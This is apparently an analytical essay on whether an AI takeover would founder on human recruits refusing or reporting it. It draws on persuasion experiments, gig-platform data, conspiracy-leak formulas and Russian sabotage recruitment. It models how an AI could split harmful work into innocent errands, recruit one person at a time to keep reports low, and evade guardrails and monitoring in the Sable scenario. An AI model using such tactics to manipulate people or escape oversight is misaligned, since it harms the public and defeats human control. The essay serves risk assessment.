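Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried RentAHuman as a worker and "didn't make a single cent", according to the full title of his account, Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even when he asked for just $5 an hour. He applied for a $10 job that involved tweeting about a podcast and never heard back. Then an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

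Rogers was willing to work for $5 an hour, yet an offer of $110 for an easy delivery came to nothing. This is only one reporter's experience over two days, but it illustrates that *s* depends on how competent the AI is as an employer as well as on how willing people are. It is also unclear how much the supposedly autonomous agents acted on their own, because Becher reports Rogers's impression that founders were closely managing them to promote their own start-ups.

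By March the site had about 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active listings, according to Becher. The listings figure may count places rather than listings, since the home page's total of "bounties" in February exactly matched the 12,049 places in Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings. Tani said that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every hundred people registered. This is some evidence that people do the work, although the figure comes from the company.

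Growth then slowed. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported the platform's figure of 776,000 sign-ups in July, and in early December RentAHuman claimed a little over 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*. The company joined the spring 2026 batch of the start-up investor Y Combinator with a team of three. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, it mentions collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. YeckehZaare found only one listing on a rival site, Human Pages, and none on another, GoHireHumans.

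### Experiments that measured action

An AI might also persuade people to do things without pay. Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, but their answers are a poor guide to what they will do.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. For most of them, the AI argued for a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, while a control group discussed something neutral. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a petition website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and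 19.7 in the second. Across versions of the AI, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was close to zero.

The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, whose effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested eight personalities for a charity's chatbot and likewise found no significant differences in how much people gave. For small acts like these, an AI's style seems to matter less than whether it can get people to talk to it.

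Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last experiment, participants had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to one of 18 professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

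Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. This is the more relevant comparison, because a recruit either carries out a role or doesn't. When the researchers contacted the participants again about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new donation decision. A fading effect wouldn't matter for a role that takes an afternoon, but Karnofsky's human allies would have to stay loyal for months or years, so the AI would have to keep persuading them.

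The same team's experiments on opinion give some idea of how close AI is to Bostrom's social manipulation superpower. AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, four of whom were former world champions. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Beating the best human persuaders by a few points is impressive, but it is still far from out-persuading everyone else on Earth combined.

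Google DeepMind's results were less consistent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that argued for one side. The AI made people significantly more willing than the cards did to sign a petition and to stake part of a bonus on an investment. It had no significant effect on donations to a political cause or on either action tested in the health experiments. Because the cards were themselves persuasive, this was a harder test than comparing the AI with a neutral chat.

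When Akbulut and colleagues instructed the model to manipulate people in the policy experiments, 30.3% of its messages contained manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. The instruction didn't make people significantly more likely to act. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so there is probably no single value of *s* even for one model and one request.

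The experiment that most resembled recruitment was by far the smallest. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers spent a week messaging two partners, a person and an AI they believed was a person. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partner with 18%.

With so few people, the AI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. The partners recommended different apps, which might explain some of the gap. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and if they count as failures, the AI's rate falls to 31%. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that provides an overall rate at which people did what an AI asked.

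The larger studies mostly report a change relative to a control group. A 20-point effect could mean that signing rose from 10% to 30%, or from 60% to 80%. Since *s* is the whole rate, an assessor also needs the starting rate. For a serious crime, that rate is presumably close to zero, and there's no reason to expect a conversation to add the same 20 points. In the petition experiments, the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI mostly got sympathisers to act, and few people sympathise with an AI takeover.

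### From harmless acts to a takeover

Everything participants did in these experiments was legal, quick and cheap. They were also paid to take part, which gave them a reason to keep listening. Someone who knowingly helps an AI seize power would risk prison, and perhaps the lives of everyone they know. Researchers can't test whether people would do this because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it would be indefensible to cause real harm to participants. The evidence therefore covers only acts much milder than the ones that matter most. A sceptic can fairly say that no persuasion study supports a high value of *s* for a knowing helper, though none shows how low the value is either.

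Mehta and Deshkumar classed some of the February listings as abusive, and the application counts they give for several of these provide some evidence of how people respond to less respectable work. A listing for creating batches of email accounts attracted 87 applications, one asking for help with one-time login codes attracted 79, and one connected with impersonating someone at work attracted 72. All three attracted more applications than the median listing, so hints of fraud evidently didn't keep people away.

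These numbers come with obvious caveats. Applying for a job is a long way from doing it, and some applicants may not have understood what the job was. Others may have been hoping to cheat the requester. Petty fraud is also much less serious than anything that would end human control. What the applications do undermine is the idea that people will turn down a job simply because it looks suspicious. (Whether they would mention it to anyone is a separate question, which concerns *r*.)

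Much of the work in a takeover might need no persuasion, which is a better reply for defenders of takeover stories than pointing to petty fraud. If an AI could divide a harmful task into parts that each look innocent, it would need only unknowing helpers, and the relevant evidence would be how often people complete ordinary paid errands. Seven of the February listings, for instance, asked workers to call a public library and report what they learned to an automated system. The purpose may have been harmless, but the workers would have had no way to tell.

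Dividing a task has a drawback, because each part becomes another role to fill. The table shows how high the success rate for each innocent part must be for the divided version to be as likely to succeed as a single knowing helper, assuming that the parts are independent and the AI approaches only one person for each.

| Success rate with one knowing helper | 3 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
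| 1% | 22% | 40% | 63% |
| 5% | 37% | 55% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% | 72% | 85% |

If only 1 person in 100 would knowingly do the whole task, splitting it into five innocent errands is more likely to succeed as long as each errand has more than a 40% chance of getting done. That seems a low bar for paid work, although Rogers's two days show that even simple errands can fail. The objection that more roles make a plan less likely to succeed therefore holds only if the added roles are about as hard to fill as the ones they replace.

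Some roles can't be divided in this way. A person who shelters an AI from shutdown for a year will work out what they are doing. Specialist work is also hard to disguise, because the people qualified to do it are best able to recognise its purpose. The commenter who doubted that an AI could tell scientists to start mass-producing a chemical weapon gave a good example of such work.

An assessor should ask, for each role in the chain, whether a sensible person doing it would realise what it was for. Suppose a chain has five roles, and the AI has a 90% chance of filling each one with an unknowing helper. It then has a 59% chance of filling all five. If one of the roles needs a knowing helper, and the chance of getting one is 2%, the overall chance drops to 1.3%. A sceptic who can identify one such role, and show that the AI has no way around it, has a much stronger case than one who only counts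 the roles.

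## Estimating the chance that a recruit exposes the plan

A low success rate doesn't stop an AI that can keep asking people, but anyone it asks might report it. The objection therefore depends on the report rate, *r*. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) notes that the idea that conspiracies fail because somebody talks goes back at least to Machiavelli. One widely reported paper quantifies this idea, but its results give the objection surprisingly little support.

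### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist and science writer David Robert Grimes supposes that a conspiracy is real and calculates how long it would last before one of its members gave it away. According to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), he began to wonder whether such plots could work because he receives many messages from people who believe that scientists are hiding something.

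He assumes that members mostly try to keep the secret, that they leak independently of one another, and that a single leak exposes and ends the conspiracy. He leaves out discovery by outsiders.

Let *p* be the chance that one member leaks in a given year. That member stays quiet with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* members stay quiet with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one leak in the year is therefore

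φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks follow a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently at random times. In such a process, the chance that nothing happens for *t* years is *e*<sup>−*t*φ</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. The chance of exposure by time *t* is whatever remains:

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>)),

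where exp(*x*) means *e*<sup>*x*</sup>. For example, suppose 1,000 people share a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of a leak in any one year is about 9.5%, and the chance of exposure within five years is about 38%.

In the original paper, Grimes also misapplied the formula to groups that shrink as their members die, and some of his curves showed the chance of exposure falling after a few decades. That is impossible, because a secret stays exposed once it has come out. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces the product *t*φ with an integral, which adds up the changing rate over time. The original paper put the chance of exposing a one-off secret above 5% at around 650 participants, whereas in the corrected version it passes 5% within ten years at about 1,328. The formula for a group of constant size is unaffected.

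Another problem is that the formula uses φ as a rate, even though φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. The expected number of leaks is therefore never more than one a year, however many people are involved, so a conspiracy always takes at least three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This is why Grimes's estimates for conspiracies of 400,000 to 700,000 people all fall between 3.2 and 3.7 years.

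For very large groups, the formula's answer depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, works in weeks and finds that a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. With the same leak rate expressed in years, the formula gives about 160 weeks. Multiplying everyone's chances of staying quiet gives a result close to the weekly one, so the yearly version underestimates exposure for huge groups. The two versions agree for a few hundred people, and a takeover plan is more likely to need that many than a million.

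### Four in a million

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from African-American men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic science, which the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst exposed in 1998.

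| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes assumed that by the time each scandal broke, the chance of exposure was at least one half. Setting *L* to one half gives *t*φ = 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). PRISM lasted six years, so φ was at least 0.693 ÷ 6, or 11.6% a year. If 30,000 people contributed equally to that rate, each had about a 4 in a million chance of leaking in a year. Grimes used this figure, the lowest of the three, in all his later calculations.

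Grimes deliberately chose a low estimate of the chance that any one conspirator exposes a plot. For PRISM he counted 30,000 people, the NSA's whole staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the program. For the Tuskegee syphilis study he counted 6,700, the modern staff of the entire Public Health Service. Counting too many people lowers the estimated chance that each one would talk. Grimes wanted a best case for the conspirators, so that nobody could accuse him of rigging the numbers if a faked Moon landing would still have been exposed within four years.

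### What the rate means for a hundred people

Grimes's formula gives little support to a takeover sceptic when the group is small. For 100 people who keep a secret for one year, it gives a 0.04% chance of exposure, or about 1 in 2,400. For five recruits over the same period, the chance is 0.002%. Ross (2022) applies the formula to longer periods in *Can You Keep a Secret?* and finds that a secret among 100 people has about a 4% chance of coming out within a century, and that the chance reaches 95% only after some 7,327 years.

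Grimes thinks successful conspiracies stay secret mainly by keeping their numbers low. At the leak rate he estimates, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with only a 5% chance of exposure. Anyone who cites him to show that a plan with a handful of human helpers would leak has therefore misread him.

But the defender of a takeover story can't use the 0.04% either. Grimes's *p* is a lower bound, so the 0.04% is too, and the real risk could be far higher. The estimate depends heavily on whom we count. In the FBI case, Grimes used the forensic laboratory's modern staff of about 500, although only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal.

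| Basis for the leak rate | Leaks per million people per year | Chance that 100 people are exposed within a year |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, all 30,000 staff | 4 | 0.04% |
| FBI, all 500 staff | 245 | 2.4% |
| FBI, only the 28 hair examiners | 4,370 | 30% |

The last row overstates the risk, since Whitehurst hadn't taken part in the fraud he exposed, and more than 28 people were evidently in a position to reveal it. Still, the estimated risk varies by a factor of more than 700 depending on which scandal we choose and whom we count as involved, so three cases can't settle how likely a recruit is to expose the plan.

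### The secrets nobody found

Hagen and Ross, both writing in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, object that Grimes could only study conspiracies that failed, since nobody can list the ones that are still secret. Ross adds that a larger sample of exposed conspiracies wouldn't help, because the hidden ones may have stayed hidden by choosing their members more carefully or punishing leaks more harshly.

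The bias could be large. Suppose ten similar conspiracies run for six years and only one is exposed. Someone who knows only about that one and assumes, as Grimes does, that its chance of exposure had reached one half will put the annual risk at 11.6%. The true figure, based on all ten, is about 1.8%. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases may push *p* up, but thinks his inflated headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but there is no way to check, because the size of the bias depends on how many conspiracies remain hidden.

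Ross also rejects the assumption that members leak independently. Someone who has kept quiet for ten years will probably keep quiet for an eleventh, and senior members can threaten junior ones. Both make a long silence more likely than the formula implies. Similarly, an AI that has filled four roles is more likely to fill the fifth than it first seemed.

Hagen also disputes the Tuskegee figure. Grimes counted from 1947 because he considered the study unethical only once penicillin was available, but the deception began in 1932 and lasted 40 years. Using 40 years lowers the estimate of *p* from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. The case doesn't refute Grimes, though Hagen claims it does because it shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for four decades. Even at Grimes's original rate, a conspiracy of 6,700 people has about a one in three chance of lasting that long. The study also wasn't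 fully secret, since its doctors were publishing their results in medical journals.

### Leaks that come too late, or that nobody believes

Another of Hagen's criticisms matters more for AI takeover. Following the philosopher David Coady, he argues that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, so later exposure is not a failure. His example is the propaganda campaign for the Iraq war. Some mainstream sources have since accepted that it was a conspiracy, but too late to affect the war.

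An assessor should therefore ask how long the plan has to stay secret. Yudkowsky's classic scenario takes about a week. At Grimes's leak rate, a member is about a fiftieth as likely to leak in a week as in a year. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies shelter AI systems for months or years, which would give the allies much longer to change their minds. So a sceptic has a better case against a slow takeover than a fast one, even if both need the same number of people.

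Grimes also assumes that any leak is fatal to a conspiracy. Hagen gives several examples of leaks that weren't. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out before Snowden. None of them made mass surveillance an acknowledged fact, whereas Snowden had documents to prove it. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, had tried several times before. Whitehurst complained to his superiors for years. Ross imagines a drunken confession to a stranger in a bar, which would technically be a leak but would probably change nothing.

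Grimes's *p* measures how often insiders talk and bring the conspiracy down, not just how often they talk. In a takeover chain, it is closer to the report rate multiplied by the stopping chance, *r* × *d*, than to *r* alone. A low *p* could mean that people rarely talk, or that they talk quite often and nobody listens. An assessor who uses *p* as a report rate and then multiplies it by a stopping chance double-counts the chance that a report is disbelieved.

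### Insiders and strangers

Grimes's *p* is also based on people who had more reason to stay silent than a stranger contacted by an AI would. NSA and FBI staff could lose their salaries, careers and colleagues by talking, and in many cases could be prosecuted. A stranger who gets an odd message from an AI has no loyalty to it and loses nothing by reporting it, except perhaps a small payment.

Most of the strangers an AI approached might never join the plan, but they could still expose it. Hagen quotes two accounting researchers, Dai and Handley-Schachler, who say a fraud may come to light through "someone who has been approached to join the conspiracy". Grimes's formula omits these people because it counts only members. If an AI recruited by asking many people, those who refused could easily outnumber those who agreed by twenty to one.

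The two rates also have different units. A leak rate is per member per year, so the risk grows with time, while a report rate is per approach, so the risk grows with the number of people asked. Finishing quickly reduces the risk of leaks, but not the risk that someone calls the police the day they are approached.

If each approach independently has a chance *r* of producing a report, the chance of at least one report in *n* approaches is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

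| Report rate per approach | 10 approaches | 100 approaches | 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If 1% of the people approached report the request, 100 approaches give a 63% chance of at least one report. Grimes's rate gives a 0.04% chance for 100 insiders over a year. For the chance to be that low with 100 strangers, only about 4 in every million people approached could report the request. That rate is hard to believe if the request is obviously criminal, but quite possible if it looks like an ordinary errand, since an unknowing helper has nothing to report.

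A low success rate hurts the AI here because it has to approach more people, any of whom might report it. With an 80% success rate, filling five roles takes about six approaches on average, and if 1% of approaches are reported, the chance of at least one report is about 6%. With a 5% success rate, it takes about 100 approaches, and the chance is about 63%. The sceptic's two claims, that people refuse and that people report, therefore reinforce each other. A sceptic who claims only that people refuse has to explain why the AI wouldn't keep asking.

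People who accept a role become members, and the leak rate then applies to them too. This adds little risk for a small plan. Five members have about a 0.1% chance of exposing it within a year at the rate for all 500 FBI staff, and about 2% at the rate for the 28 examiners. Unless *r* is tiny, most of the risk from recruits comes while the AI is still looking for them.

I haven't yet given a value for *r* because there is no good one to give.

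We can't estimate the reporting rate, *r*, from the persuasion experiments, because their requests were harmless and nobody would think of reporting them. The rate must also vary with the request, so a single average is misleading, as it was for success rates. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, depending on how suspicious the AI's requests look. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report in 100 approaches is 47%, compared with 63% if *r* were known to be 1%.

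### Saboteurs hired online

The closest human comparison is the sabotage campaign in Europe that Western officials attribute to Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working in Europe under diplomatic cover, and Russia turned to local people instead. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports that the risk firm Dragonfly found Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Russia's foreign minister has denied that his country is waging a hybrid war.

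Many of the people who replaced the officers are much like the recruits in a takeover story. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank, published a study of the campaign in November 2026. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) describes the study's largest group by far as unskilled people recruited in large numbers, often criminals or vulnerable individuals found online. Some may not know the purpose of what they are doing. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also says that some had no idea they were working for Moscow.

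The fullest published count of participants comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including foiled plots, and 172 people involved in them. About 95% of these people had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive. Only 26 held clearly pro-Kremlin views, and all but one of them knew whom they were working for.

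### What the counts leave out

None of this gives the report rate *r*, because the published totals don't include how many people the recruiters approached or how many of those told the authorities. Police can also identify a saboteur from camera footage or other evidence without anyone having talked. Grimes's formula and a calculation based only on *r* both omit this kind of discovery, so an assessor has to add it separately.

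The 172 people aren't everyone who took part, either. They only slightly outnumber the incidents, even though about 90% of them acted with at least one other person. This is partly because some groups carried out several attacks, but many participants have probably never been identified. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely found out who was responsible.

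The public record here also lacks the hidden cases that concern Grimes's critics, both successes and failures. Some successful attacks must have passed for accidents or ordinary crime. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, ICCT and GLOBSEC's earlier report cautioned that the number of disrupted plots could be significantly higher than the public count, because intelligence services keep their operations secret. If many of the undisclosed plots failed because somebody reported a recruitment attempt, the public record makes recruits look more discreet than they are.

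Delays also distort the trend. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its update, 29 had happened before the new monitoring period but came to light later. A fall in the most recent figures may therefore mean only that investigators haven't finished.

### Did arrests stop the campaign?

Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, according to IISS figures (bne IntelliNews, *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says*, 2026). The number then seemed to drop. An analyst cited in Small Wars Journal (2025) counted only four cases of sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, and the IISS also reported a decline. According to the same Small Wars Journal article, European countermeasures probably contributed, though this is hard to prove. ICCT later found eight more incidents from early 2025, so the drop may have been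 smaller than it first appeared.

The decline in incidents didn't last. The IISS counted 55 incidents in a wave from November 2024 to March 2025, 61 in another from September to December 2025, and 25 in August and September 2026. In September 2025, as the largest of these waves was starting, Serbian authorities arrested 11 people connected to several incidents. Over the year to September 2026, sabotage rose by 16%, arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from 4 to 11. Dragonfly's broader count of hybrid attacks, which includes cyber operations, rose by 62% to its highest level since the war began.

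The waves don't prove that arrests have no effect, since the campaign might have grown faster without the arrests. Poland's internal security service reported in May 2026 that Russia was moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks. One possible reason is that amateurs kept getting caught or botching the job, which would support the sceptic. But six months later the IISS found that unskilled recruits were by far the largest group, so Russia hadn't stopped using them.

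The record shows that exposing recruits, even dozens of them, needn't end the operation that hired them. One critic told the German broadcaster DW that Europe wants to act against the people Russia recruits but has not stopped the online activity Russia uses to find them. A recruit who knows about only one errand can tell the police about that errand and perhaps a contact, but the organiser is in another country.

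This counts against the premise that any exposure is fatal, though less than it first appears. European governments have publicly blamed Russia for years but can't arrest the people in charge. An AI without a state to protect it would be in a much weaker position once exposed, because its operators might be able to switch it off.

Russia's sabotage campaign also differs from a takeover plan in its aims. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, argues in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks serve Russia by creating fear and draining security resources. There is some evidence that they drain resources. After explosions on a Polish railway line in November 2025 that hurt nobody, Poland deployed 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure, according to Daily Sabah. A saboteur caught on the way to a target may therefore still have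 been worth the money. In a takeover chain, a courier who gets caught has delivered nothing, and the next step can't begin.

Russia hasn't achieved its larger goal either. The IISS found that sabotage had neither significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine nor led European governments to abandon Kyiv, and that European defence spending rose by around 12% in both 2024 and 2025. Hagen argued that a conspiracy can succeed despite exposure, but the sabotage campaign has survived years of exposure without succeeding. A sceptic can therefore accept that reports might not end an AI's recruitment and still doubt that the recruits would win it control.

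## Allowing for many parallel attempts

Most of the arithmetic so far has given the AI one try at each step. Defenders of takeover stories reply that a capable AI would get many tries and would need only one of them to work. They often call the risk "disjunctive", but they use the word for three different claims:

- An AI can approach many people for the same role, and one willing person is enough.
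- An AI can pursue many different plans, and one successful plan is enough.
- Humanity must pass many tests to survive the arrival of advanced AI, and failing one of them is enough for ruin.

The claim about approaching many people is the most direct reply to the recruitment objection and the easiest to quantify. Nate Soares's claim about humanity's tests has little to do with recruits, though people sometimes cite it as if it settled the matter.

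*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that real disasters mix the two structures. A disaster might happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third holds alone. A takeover chain with several candidates per role also mixes them, because the AI must fill every role, but any one of the candidates can fill a given role. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model cyberattacks this way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiply the chances of all the phases an attack requires, but an attacker can complete the first phase in either of two ways.

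### Ten candidates for each role

Suppose a chain has five roles and each approach has a 30% chance of success, far below the 80% in the earlier examples. If the AI makes only one approach per role, as a sceptic would assume, it fills all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

If the AI approaches ten people for each role, the probability that all ten fail to do the job is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The AI therefore has a 97.2% chance of filling any one role and an 87% chance of filling all five. The chance of filling all five was about 1 in 400 before, and people are just as unwilling now. If refusals do not set the AI back and candidates decide independently, this is a complete answer to the claim that people would refuse.

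But some of those people might report the approach. Suppose, as the strict version of the objection does, that any report ends the whole attempt. If the AI approaches *n* people for a role, the chance that none of them reports it is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That includes the cases in which all *n* quietly decline, which have probability (1 − *r* − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> and leave the role empty. Subtracting them gives the chance that the AI fills the role without a report. For five roles, the chance of success is therefore

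((1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *r* − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>5</sup>.

The table gives the results for a success rate of 30%.

| Approaches per role | No reports | 1% of approaches reported | 5% of approaches reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 53% | 7% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 8% | under 0.001% |

If the people an AI approaches might report it, approaching more of them raises its chances at first and then lowers them, because each new candidate is less likely to be needed but just as likely to call the police. If nobody reported it, more approaches would always help. At a report rate of 5%, the AI's chances never rise above about 12%. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes a similar effect in nuclear security, where adding guards can increase the risks they are there to reduce.

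### Asking one person at a time

The table is unfair to the AI in assuming that it approaches everyone at once, including people it turns out not to need. The AI could instead ask one person at a time and move on only after a refusal, as an employer with one vacancy often would.

Let *f* be the chance that the AI eventually fills a role this way, with an unlimited supply of candidates. The first approach succeeds with probability *s*. With probability 1 − *s* − *r* the person quietly declines, and the AI is back where it started, with the same chance *f* as before. So

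*f* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *r*) × *f*, which gives *f* = *s* / (*s* + *r*).

| Report rate | Chance of filling one role | Chance of filling all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 85% |
| 5% | 86% | 46% |
| 20% | 60% | 8% |

The formula depends only on how many people do the job for each person who reports it, so quiet refusals don't affect the result. A recruiter with a 3% success rate and a 0.1% report rate does as well as one with 30% and 1%, though it has to ask about ten times as many people. Evidence that most people ignore strange messages therefore doesn't support the sceptic's objection here, unless it also shows that a fair share of the rest would tell someone.

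Approaching more candidates makes up for those who refuse, but not for those who report the AI's request. If each candidate has a chance *s* of doing the job and *r* of reporting it, the chance of filling a role can't rise above *s* / (*s* + *r*), however many candidates are available. The limit for the whole chain is the product of the limits for its roles. For even odds of filling five roles, candidates must be about 6.7 times as likely to do the job as to report it. For ten roles, they must be about 14 times as likely. The required ratio is roughly 1.4 times the number of roles, so longer chains are harder, as a sceptic would argue, but the difficulty grows far more slowly than the simple product suggests.

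The assumption of unlimited candidates favors the AI. Suppose only three people in the world could fill one of the five roles, perhaps because it requires access to a particular building. At a 1% report rate, the AI fills that role 65% of the time, and its chance of filling all five drops from 85% to 57%. Waiting for answers also gives the people already recruited more time to talk.

Assuming that every report stops the attempt favours the sceptic. If only some do, *r* in these formulas becomes *r* × *d*, the report rate multiplied by the chance that a report stops the attempt.

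### Starting the whole chain again

An AI that can replace someone who refuses keeps the people it has already recruited. If a single refusal forced it to start over, many attempts would help it much less.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out the mathematics for cyberattacks. A target has *n* defences, and an attack gets past each one with probability *p*. If *N* attacks are independent, the chance that at least one gets past everything is

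*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Each role in a takeover chain corresponds to a defence. With five roles and a 30% chance of filling each, one run through the chain succeeds 0.24% of the time, so the AI needs about 285 independent runs for a 50% chance of at least one success. Each further role more than triples that number. By comparison, replacing unwilling people role by role gave an 87% chance of success with 50 approaches.

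Lohn's main conclusion favours defenders. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time leave five attackers with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach. By the same formula, 25 such defences would keep the chance that low against a million attackers. Adding a few barriers can therefore offset a very large increase in attempts, if an attacker has to pass them all in a single attempt.

Lohn also considers attackers that learn, so that once they beat a defence, it stays beaten. This is closer to an AI that fills its roles one by one. The defender relies on detecting the attacker during one of its many tries. In Lohn's example, a target has 15 defences, each of which takes an average of 20 tries to beat, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each try. Over nearly 300 tries, a single attacker has about a 1 in 2 million chance of getting through unnoticed. With 100,000 attackers, the chance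 that any of them does so is still less than 5%.

That example favours the sceptic, but largely because of the numbers it assumes. An AI that succeeds in 30% of its approaches needs only about 17 to fill five roles, so it has far fewer chances to be caught than an attacker that needs hundreds.

### Sable, and the routes it didn't take

The best-known statement of the claim about many plans was made to defend a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which a fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. As Kraus (2025) summarises the story in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Sable gets round its safety guardrails, steals a copy of itself, runs that copy unmonitored, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants.

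Kraus objects that Sable is far from guaranteed to get past one obstacle after another, and that each obstacle is a place where people could stop it. If companies took warning signs more seriously, or guarded their models better, a real Sable might fail early. This applies the conjunctive objection to the whole story, in which recruits are only one possible weak point.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the objection. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that each choice in the scenario may seem plausible by itself, but that it doesn't take many for the whole path to become very unlikely. They say the story was never a forecast. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the same site, describes Sable's path as "one route among many that all lead to the same endpoint". They say that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but that they had no room for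 them. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario and kept trying to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

This is a sound reply to anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the details in Sable's story and presents the result as the chance of a takeover. A life insurer can be confident that nearly all of today's ninety-year-olds will die within twenty years, without knowing what any of them will die of. But the insurer relies on mortality tables, and we have no equivalent for AI takeover. The sceptic disputes that most routes from a misaligned AI lead to takeover, and the existence of other routes doesn't show that any of them is likely to work.

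*Why did you pick this setup?* sketches three other ways the story could begin. Researchers might find a breakthrough in long-term memory or learning, progress might stall for a decade before a new algorithm restarts it, or AI might improve gradually, with no breakthrough, until coordinated AIs could cut humanity out. These alternatives change how AI becomes powerful but not what it does about people who refuse or report, so a reader who doubts that part of Sable's story has no new reason to believe it.

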